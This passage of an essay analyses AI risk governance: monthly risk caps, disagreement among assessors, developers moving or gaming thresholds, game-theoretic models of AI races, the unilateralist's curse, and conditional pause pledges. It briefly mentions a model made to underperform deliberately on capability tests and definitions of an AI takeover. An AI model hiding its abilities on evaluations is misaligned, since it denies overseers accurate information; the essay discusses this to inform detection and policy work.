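Gan chose the assumed productivity of safety research so that a year's pause at the start would reduce the risk from 75 to 40 percent. Those two figures come from the AI Futures Project's example, and both are judgements. Nobody has measured the productivity of safety research in this way, and a regulator who could not rule out that it was half the assumed value could not promise to meet both the ceiling and the deadline.

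Meeting the ceiling guarantees much less safety than the 8 percent figure suggests. A company could meet it every month for 30 months and still leave a 77 percent chance of catastrophe. The low risk comes from the year of early safety research. In simulations of a different policy, which slows development only when the hazard reaches the ceiling, the effect on total risk ranges from a fall of 74 percentage points to a rise of 24, depending on how safety research works. A late slowdown can increase the risk because it prolongs the time spent with a model that is already dangerous.

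### Who measures the risk

A risk cap works only if someone can produce a risk estimate that the company, the government and the public will accept. When assessors disagree, whoever chooses them and weights their estimates can decide whether the company passes. Suppose one assessor puts a company's risk at 3 percent a month and another puts it at 0.02 percent. With equal weights, the average is 1.5 percent, which exceeds a 1 percent cap. If the higher estimate gets only a quarter of the weight, the average is 0.8 percent and the company passes.

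Even defining an AI takeover is hard. The AI Futures Project suggests that a takeover might count as having happened once a company's chief executive can no longer switch off its data centre, or only after a billion deaths. Waiting for the deaths could leave governments unable to act, but people may not agree that losing the ability to switch off a data centre is a catastrophe.

Abaluck (2026), in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, proposes that an outside or government agency run AI systems with read-only access to every leading laboratory's code, training runs and research notes. Each system would forecast the probability of specific events, such as a biological disaster, over the next one to twelve months, and a high forecast would trigger regulation. This could give a warning before a dangerous capability shows up in tests. But the forecasting systems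 would be built on advanced AI models, and nobody can check their accuracy on catastrophes that have never happened.

Assessment also requires institutions that may not exist yet. A deadline for outside audits, for example, achieves little if there are no qualified auditors. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposed American framework for listing requirements such as severe-risk evaluations and outside audits without setting out what has to be in place first.

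### Scoring just below the line

A threshold gives developers a reason to score just below it. If a company could choose its own assessor, it could pass simply because honest assessors disagree. Suppose its true risk is over the threshold, and each assessor has a 30 percent chance of wrongly putting it under. With five independent assessors, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.7^5, or 83 percent. The AI Futures Project's plan reduces this problem by using the same assessors' weights for every company.

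Developers can also influence what counts as dangerous. In 2018 and 2019, two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people. Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond within seconds to a malfunction of the flight-control software involved. It therefore classified the malfunction as less than catastrophic, so the one-in-a-billion limit did not apply.

A company might make a model deliberately underperform on capability tests. The AI Futures Project thinks that auditors could usually detect this by giving the model extra training on the tested tasks and looking for hidden ability. Risk estimates are harder to police, because an assessor who yields to pressure can always call the result a matter of judgement. The project therefore suggests starting with rules that auditors can check more easily, such as requiring companies to use at least 70 percent of their computing power to serve outside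 customers.

### Moving the limit

A developer that reaches its own limit can change it. An early draft of xAI's framework set specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's thresholds on hacking tests, according to Stelling and colleagues. The final framework, published the following month, no longer contained the thresholds.

Other frameworks let companies change the limit without revising the framework. OpenAI and Anthropic both included clauses that let them take competitors' behaviour into account. In its 2025 version, Anthropic reasoned that if another developer had already released a dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards, its own addition to the risk would be small. That may be true for each company, but if all of them reason this way, the least careful one determines how strict the others' safeguards are.

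The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) urged Anthropic to reverse the weakening of its commitment to pause, and to replace qualitative thresholds with numerical ones tied to risk. The index's grades should be read with caution. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk, the grades rest largely on public documents, and only five of the nine companies completed the institute's survey. However, the change in Anthropic's commitment is visible in the documents themselves.

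Some changes are justified, such as relaxing the recombinant DNA rules after reassuring tests. Koh and Sanguanmoo's limit on scaling is also meant to change as evidence arrives, but the regulator makes the change rather than the developer. To tell a justified change from a convenient one, outsiders need to know what new evidence led to it and whether the developer already had a model that exceeded the old limit. Stelling and colleagues found that companies had weakened some commitments without a clear justification.

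### Why a rough limit can still help

The best defence of a rough threshold is that people judge risk differently once they have something to lose by stopping. Before a model exists, a company can set a limit without knowing how much money obeying it will cost. A week before release, employees may want to finish, investors may expect revenue, and a competitor may be about to launch.

Suppose the true risk of a release is 4 percent and the company would normally accept 1 percent. Under pressure, its staff persuade themselves that the risk is only 2 percent and that 2 percent is acceptable, so they release the model. If the company had fixed the limit at 1 percent in advance, the 2 percent estimate would still have stopped the release. The limit works here even if nobody can show that 1 percent is the right number. It would not work if the staff could persuade themselves that the risk was 0.9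 percent, so outside measurement matters as much as the limit.

A test that a model has clearly passed is harder to dispute than an estimate of risk, which favors capability thresholds, but the test may measure the wrong thing. A regulator could use both, halting development when a model crosses a capability threshold and having outsiders assess the risk to decide whether it may resume. Any monthly risk allowance would also need a limit on the total for the whole industry. For example, keeping the total risk from three companies below 5 percent over 30 months would limit each company to about 0.06 percent a month.

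A limit agreed in advance also has to hold when keeping it becomes expensive. A company can drop a limit it set for itself, and Anthropic's 2026 rules make a pause depend partly on whether Anthropic has a significant lead over its competitors.

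## Does stopping help if others continue?

Anthropic's clause about its lead reflects a common worry in the industry that if one company stops, it may lose its market to competitors, whose products may pose the same danger. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing view among American AI leaders that progress may soon make a slowdown necessary, but that no company can risk slowing down alone.

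### Two developers

Suppose two developers are deciding whether to build a powerful technology. Whoever finishes first gains 10 units, and the other loses 10. If the technology causes a disaster, both lose 90 instead. If both build, each has an even chance of finishing first, and only the first version affects the outcome. The table gives the first developer's expected payoff, then the second's.

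| Who builds | 5 percent risk of disaster | 20 percent risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Only the first | 5, −14 | −10, −26 |
| Only the second | −14, 5 | −26, −10 |
| Both | −4.5, −4.5 | −18, −18 |

At 5 percent risk, the developers face a *prisoner's dilemma*. Each does better by building, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither built. When both build, they lose 9 units between them. If one quits, their joint loss is still 9 units (5 − 14), because the other builds the same technology with the same risk. If the remaining developer is less careful and the risk rises to 8 percent, the joint loss grows to 14.4 units.

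At 20 percent risk, a developer prefers to pause if the other pauses and to build if the other builds. Game theorists call this a *stag hunt*, after hunters who can catch a stag only by working together. The forum post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* applies this model to AI and shows that the game becomes a stag hunt when the risk exceeds the threshold given by the stopping rule, here 10/(10 + 90), or 10 percent. Above that level, neither side gains by breaking an agreement to pause if each is confident the other will keep it.

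The threshold does not depend on how bad it is to lose the race, as the post points out. But the worse losing would be, the more confident each side has to be that the other will pause. At 20 percent risk and a loss of 10 units, a developer should pause if it thinks the other is at least 44 percent likely to pause. With a loss of 20 units, that figure rises to 55 percent. If the loss stayed at 10 but the risk were only 11 percent, it would be 90 percent. Verification is therefore most important when the risk is only slightly above the threshold.

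The answer changes again if each version can cause a disaster on its own. With two independent risks of 20 percent, the chance of at least one disaster is 36 percent, and each developer's payoff when both build falls to −32.4. A developer that pauses alone gets −26, so it should stop even if the other continues. Laboratories that work on dangerous viruses fit this case, because each one adds another place a virus could escape from. Superintelligence fits the original table better if the first system could block all later ones, as the post assumes.

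### "If we do not, someone worse will"

The argument that stopping won't help because others will continue is plausible only if someone else would develop the technology nearly as soon. If the next developer is five years behind, quitting gives safety researchers up to five more years. Stopping can also slow rivals, because they learn from the developer's work. *Agreements Have a Clock* models a country six months behind the leader that gets 81 percent of its initial progress from the leader's discoveries. If the leader halted, the follower would need 12 months to catch up instead of six. The 81 percent is derived from the model's assumptions about the lag and the catch-up time, and nobody has measured it.

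The developer must also be safer than its rivals by enough to make up for the extra competition. Suppose a careless company working alone would have a 12 percent chance of causing a disaster, and a careful company would have an 8 percent chance. If the careful company enters and is equally likely to win, the average risk falls to 10 percent. But if the race leads both companies to cut corners, adding 3 percentage points to each risk, the average rises to 13 percent and the careful company has made matters worse. Entering lowers the risk only if

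chance of winning × (rival's risk − own risk) > risk added by competition.

The left-hand side is 0.5 × 4, or 2 points. A company with a one-in-four chance of winning could justify adding only 1 point.

Some developers would add that a leading company can influence its rivals and the government. This is a reason to stay only if the company would lose that influence by leaving and its rivals copy its precautions. The best evidence would be a burdensome safeguard that competitors adopted because the company had adopted it first. But a company that relaxes its rules also gives its rivals a reason to relax theirs.

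Every competitor can argue at the same time that stopping won't help if others continue. Five companies may each believe they are the most careful, but at most one of them is right. Each might be correct that its own exit would barely change the risk, even though the risk would disappear if all five left. Governments can reason the same way. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if they considered falling behind a rival unacceptable.

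This reasoning can lead companies to keep racing even when the race is no longer worth winning. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide their resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. In the model, more of the industry's resources go to speed as the number of firms grows. Above a critical number, firms keep racing even though achieving AGI has negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in an article by UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

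The same model can explain why some executives warn about AI while investing billions in it, and why they might sincerely want regulation. The model doesn't show that they are sincere, because a company could ask for rules that mainly burden its smaller competitors.

### What rivals know about each other

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, is an early model of such a race. Each team has an ability c, drawn at random, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. If the winner's level of safety is s, the chance of disaster is 1 − s. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely, where e, also between 0 and 1, measures the enmity between the teams.

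Suppose there are two teams, both know each other's ability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. The other team can win by cutting its safety to just below s − Δ, where s is the leader's level. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e) × s to it. The leader therefore keeps its lead only if

s − Δ ≤ (1 − e) × s, which rearranges to s ≤ Δ/e.

With a lead of 0.2 and maximum enmity, the leader can maintain a safety level of only 0.2, which leaves an 80 percent chance of disaster. If the teams were tied, they would give up safety altogether.

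Extra teams and extra enmity make a disaster more likely. Surprisingly, extra information tends to as well. If abilities range from 0 to 1 and enmity is at its maximum, the equations give a 50 percent risk when neither team knows anyone's ability, including its own, and an average risk of 67 percent when both abilities are public. A team that knows it is just behind can win by cutting safety slightly, while a team that doesn't know its position gains little from a small cut because it may be far ahead or far behind.

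However, the risk can be higher when each team knows only its own ability than when all abilities are public. If enmity is 0.5, the same equations give a risk of 56 percent in the first case and 42 percent in the second, compared with zero when no team knows any team's ability, including its own.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) supports part of this account. Participants who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development, which was faster. They also responded to what their opponent had done in the previous round. People playing a game have much less at stake than a company does, so the experiment is better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size.

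Teams in the 2016 model choose once and cannot respond to each other. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let two firms change speed at any time, while safety improves at a fixed rate below the firms' top speed. A disaster can happen only while the more advanced firm is ahead of safety. Let g be the speed of safety progress as a share of top speed, and a the rate at which both firms' profits would grow if they raced. Two level firms prefer keeping pace with safety to racing forever if the hazard rate is above

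(1 − g) × a.

For example, if racing would raise profits by 4 percent a year and safety improves at half of top speed, pacing is better when the hazard is above 2 percent a year. (This assumes a constant hazard whenever the firms are ahead of safety.)

Firms may race even if they would all prefer to pace together. Fudenberg and Koh find that only racing is stable when the hazard is low, and only pacing when it is high. In between, either can be stable, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other. Pacing is harder to sustain if firms can hide their progress, because a firm that breaks away can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Information about rivals is therefore useful when it lets firms respond quickly to cheating, but dangerous when a team mainly learns from it that it must gamble to catch up.

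Whether a firm stops also depends on how much it trusts its rival to stop. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms for which stopping is permanent. Each learns late that the other has stopped, and each suspects that the other may be the type that never stops. If trust is low, both continue until disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, they may either stop immediately or race to disaster. Faster detection can at first make early stopping less likely, because each firm would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped. A firm can safely stop first only if detection is faster still.

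### What one company's restraint achieves

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much a single company could achieve by slowing down. It starts from the AI Futures Project's scenario, in which three companies working at full speed would complete development in 18 months, with a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. If the companies followed a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, development would take 69 months and the risk would be 6 percent.

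The gap arises because delay is much less attractive to one company than to all of them together. A racing company accepts another month of delay only if it lowers cumulative hazard by at least 0.083, while a reduction of 0.0025 is enough under the common rule. The racing company needs a larger reduction because it counts only a third of the hazard it creates, and because each month of delay lowers its chance of winning the market.

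Gan chose the strength of that second effect to make the model produce the assumed racing speed, so the model is not a test of whether competition explains the speed of real companies. If the risk at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the common rule still lowers it to about 4 percent, but the racing company's requirement for accepting a month of delay is about seven times the common rule's, rather than 33 times.

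If one of the three companies adopts the slow pace alone, its rivals reduce the share of computing power they spend on research from 50 to 35 percent. The risk falls from 75 to 57 percent. This 18-point fall is 27 percent of the reduction under the common rule, a share Gan stresses is small, but it would still be a very large benefit. Most of it doesn't depend on the rivals' response. If they carried on as before, the risk would still fall to about 61 percent by the model's equations, because each company contributes a third of the hazard. That part of the benefit would disappear in a race where only the first system matters.

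When one company slows down, its rivals may slow down too, or they may speed up. According to UChicago Harris, in a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a firm that convincingly commits to caution leads its competitors to slow down as well. In Gan's model with three companies, a small slowdown by one makes the others speed up if the prize is worth less than three times what each company would have without it.

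Gan also finds that companies would slow to the common pace if they all published their capability discoveries immediately, because none could get ahead. In practice, companies publish late and keep some research private, and foreign competitors can read what they publish. In Gan's model, the White House AI safety accord that six companies signed in September 2026 would not slow the race, because it covers safety controls and audits but not speed.

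### The unilateralist's curse

Developers may also disagree about whether a project is harmful at all. Suppose five groups could each carry out a project that is in fact harmful, and each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly judging it worthwhile. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one proceeds is

1 − 0.9^5 = 41 percent.

If 20 groups each have an independent 10 percent chance of going ahead with a technology, the chance that at least one does is 88 percent. The most optimistic group decides for everyone, and it is likely to be too optimistic. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this the *unilateralist's curse*.

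In 1939, Leo Szilard asked fellow nuclear physicists to keep research on chain reactions secret so that Germany could not use it. Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris published its results anyway, and the attempt at secrecy soon failed.

One remedy is for the groups to share their evidence before anyone acts. Another is for each group to consider what the others' inaction implies. Suppose a project is as likely to be harmful as not, and each of the five groups judges such projects correctly nine times out of ten. If one group favours the project but the other four reject it, the odds are 729 to 1 that it is harmful.

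A group can also defer to a vote or a regulator. If a majority of the five had to approve, the chance that a harmful project proceeds would fall from 41 to 0.9 percent. Both figures hold only if the groups make mistakes independently. Groups that rely on the same flawed study will tend to be wrong together, and a vote would then help much less.

Deference can also block good projects. If all five groups had to agree and each had a 10 percent chance of wrongly rejecting a good project, they would block it 41 percent of the time, because the most pessimistic group would decide for everyone. A majority vote makes wrongly approving or rejecting a project rare, but it fails when one group has noticed something that the others have missed. The first scientists to warn about a danger are usually in a minority, as Molina and Rowland were when they warned about CFCs.

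A sensible compromise is to defer before taking an irreversible step that puts other people at risk, but not before stopping one's own work or issuing a warning, unless the warning contains instructions for causing the harm. People can check a warning and reject it if it is wrong.

### How a pause can backfire

In the most familiar case, a pause does the harm Bostrom warns of because careful developers stop and careless ones take the lead. *Agreements Have a Clock* describes a less obvious case, in which rules that make the leading country's own development safer raise the risk for the world. A monthly cap on risk slows the leader mainly in the late stages, when systems are very capable and the follower can catch up. Rules that require companies to reserve computing power for customers and safety research spread the delay more evenly.

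A pause can also make later progress faster. In the same model, computing power keeps growing while development is frozen, so the time the follower needs to catch up falls from 12 months to less than six after two years. Anyone who cheats therefore gains more as the pause goes on, and the other side has less time to respond.

An early pause gives researchers little to study, as in Bostrom's multiphase model, and may use up the public's patience before a pause would be most useful. A pause may also be hard to end. If nobody has agreed what evidence would justify restarting, officials can always ask for more, and people who could have benefited from the technology die in the meantime. A ban on open commercial work might also push development into secret military programmes, where outsiders could not check its safety.

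People who favour pausing have replies to most of these points. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who consider superintelligence almost certainly fatal, want a worldwide ban on developing it that also covers the computing infrastructure for advanced AI and research into better algorithms. If the ban worked, neither chips nor better algorithms would accumulate while development was frozen. But it would require far more control over ordinary computing and research than a pause in training the largest models would.

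Plan A, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, has the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause in 2035 and restart in 2040. Each country declares its computing power, and inspectors count chips and audit data centres. The restart date addresses the concern that a pause would never end. To avoid pausing too soon, the two countries have six years after the agreement to build the inspection system.

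On careless rivals, *Against Racing to AGI* argues that international cooperation, perhaps combined with deterrence, would bring most of the supposed benefits of racing at much smaller risk. This is persuasive if each country can detect cheating in time. In one example from *Agreements Have a Clock*, a pause remains worthwhile for both sides for about 19 months. This rises to about 25 months if both also do verified safety research, or to about 32 if the cost of monitoring is halved instead. If monitoring costs twice as much, no agreement is possible. These figures depend on assumed national interests, but even the longest pause is much shorter than Plan A's five years.

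### Promises that depend on others

In January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed that this would be better but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach, according to *Racing to Ruin*. Several later proposals try to make restraint conditional on what others do.

Anthropic pledged in its earlier safety policy to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under a new version that took effect on 24 February 2026, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, Semafor reported at the time. The change is a reasonable response to the fear that pausing alone would only help a less careful company. The new rule also resembles the leader's best choice in the 2016 race model, where a larger lead allows more safety.

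But the rule offers the least protection in a close race, when companies have the strongest reason to cut corners. Even if every company adopted it, at most one could have a significant lead at any time, and two companies that were level would both be free to continue. Anthropic also has to judge for itself whether it has a significant lead, although it cannot see its rivals' unreleased models.

The open letter "Pacing the Frontier" appeared on 28 July 2026. Willison, a software developer, reports that 1,324 employees of leading AI companies signed it, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. The letter asks the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development. It states that society "may need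 the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026), but it does not commit anyone to slow down.

In September 2026, Amodei went further in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", which proposes slowing capability growth so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Gan reports that Amodei argued this could gain a year or two. The essay's three steps are independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination of pace across the industry, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for its competitors, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same, but the slowdown itself still depends on agreement.

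| Proposal | When would a company have to slow down? | What would others need to verify? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2026 policy | When its safeguards are inadequate and it has a significant lead | Its safeguards, and how advanced its rivals' unreleased models are |
| "Pacing the Frontier" | Only under a later agreement or law | Whether the new tools can detect hidden development |
| Amodei's proposal | When companies or countries agree on a slower pace | Each company's use of computing power, and each country's chips and data centres |

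Counting chips is easier than finding out what they are used for. Inspectors can see that a data centre is running, but they also need to know whether it is serving customers, testing safety or training a stronger model. If companies agree to shift the computing power they free up to safety research, someone has to check that the research isn't also improving capabilities. Evaluators inside the companies could do this, but they would need access to code and plans that competitors must not see.

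A pause agreed between competitors may also be illegal under American antitrust law, as Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* *Coordinated Pausing* also names antitrust law as a major obstacle, and describes four possible arrangements: voluntary pauses under public pressure, an agreement among developers, a scheme with a shared auditor, and a legal duty to test models and stop if they show dangerous capabilities.

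With a legal duty, competitors would not need to make a deal among themselves, and companies that would have refused one would still be bound. Critics of pacing worry that government intervention would mainly protect the leading companies' profits. Limiting the pace of only the most advanced models would reduce that problem by letting smaller developers catch up, but it would also shrink the lead on which Anthropic's promise to pause depends.
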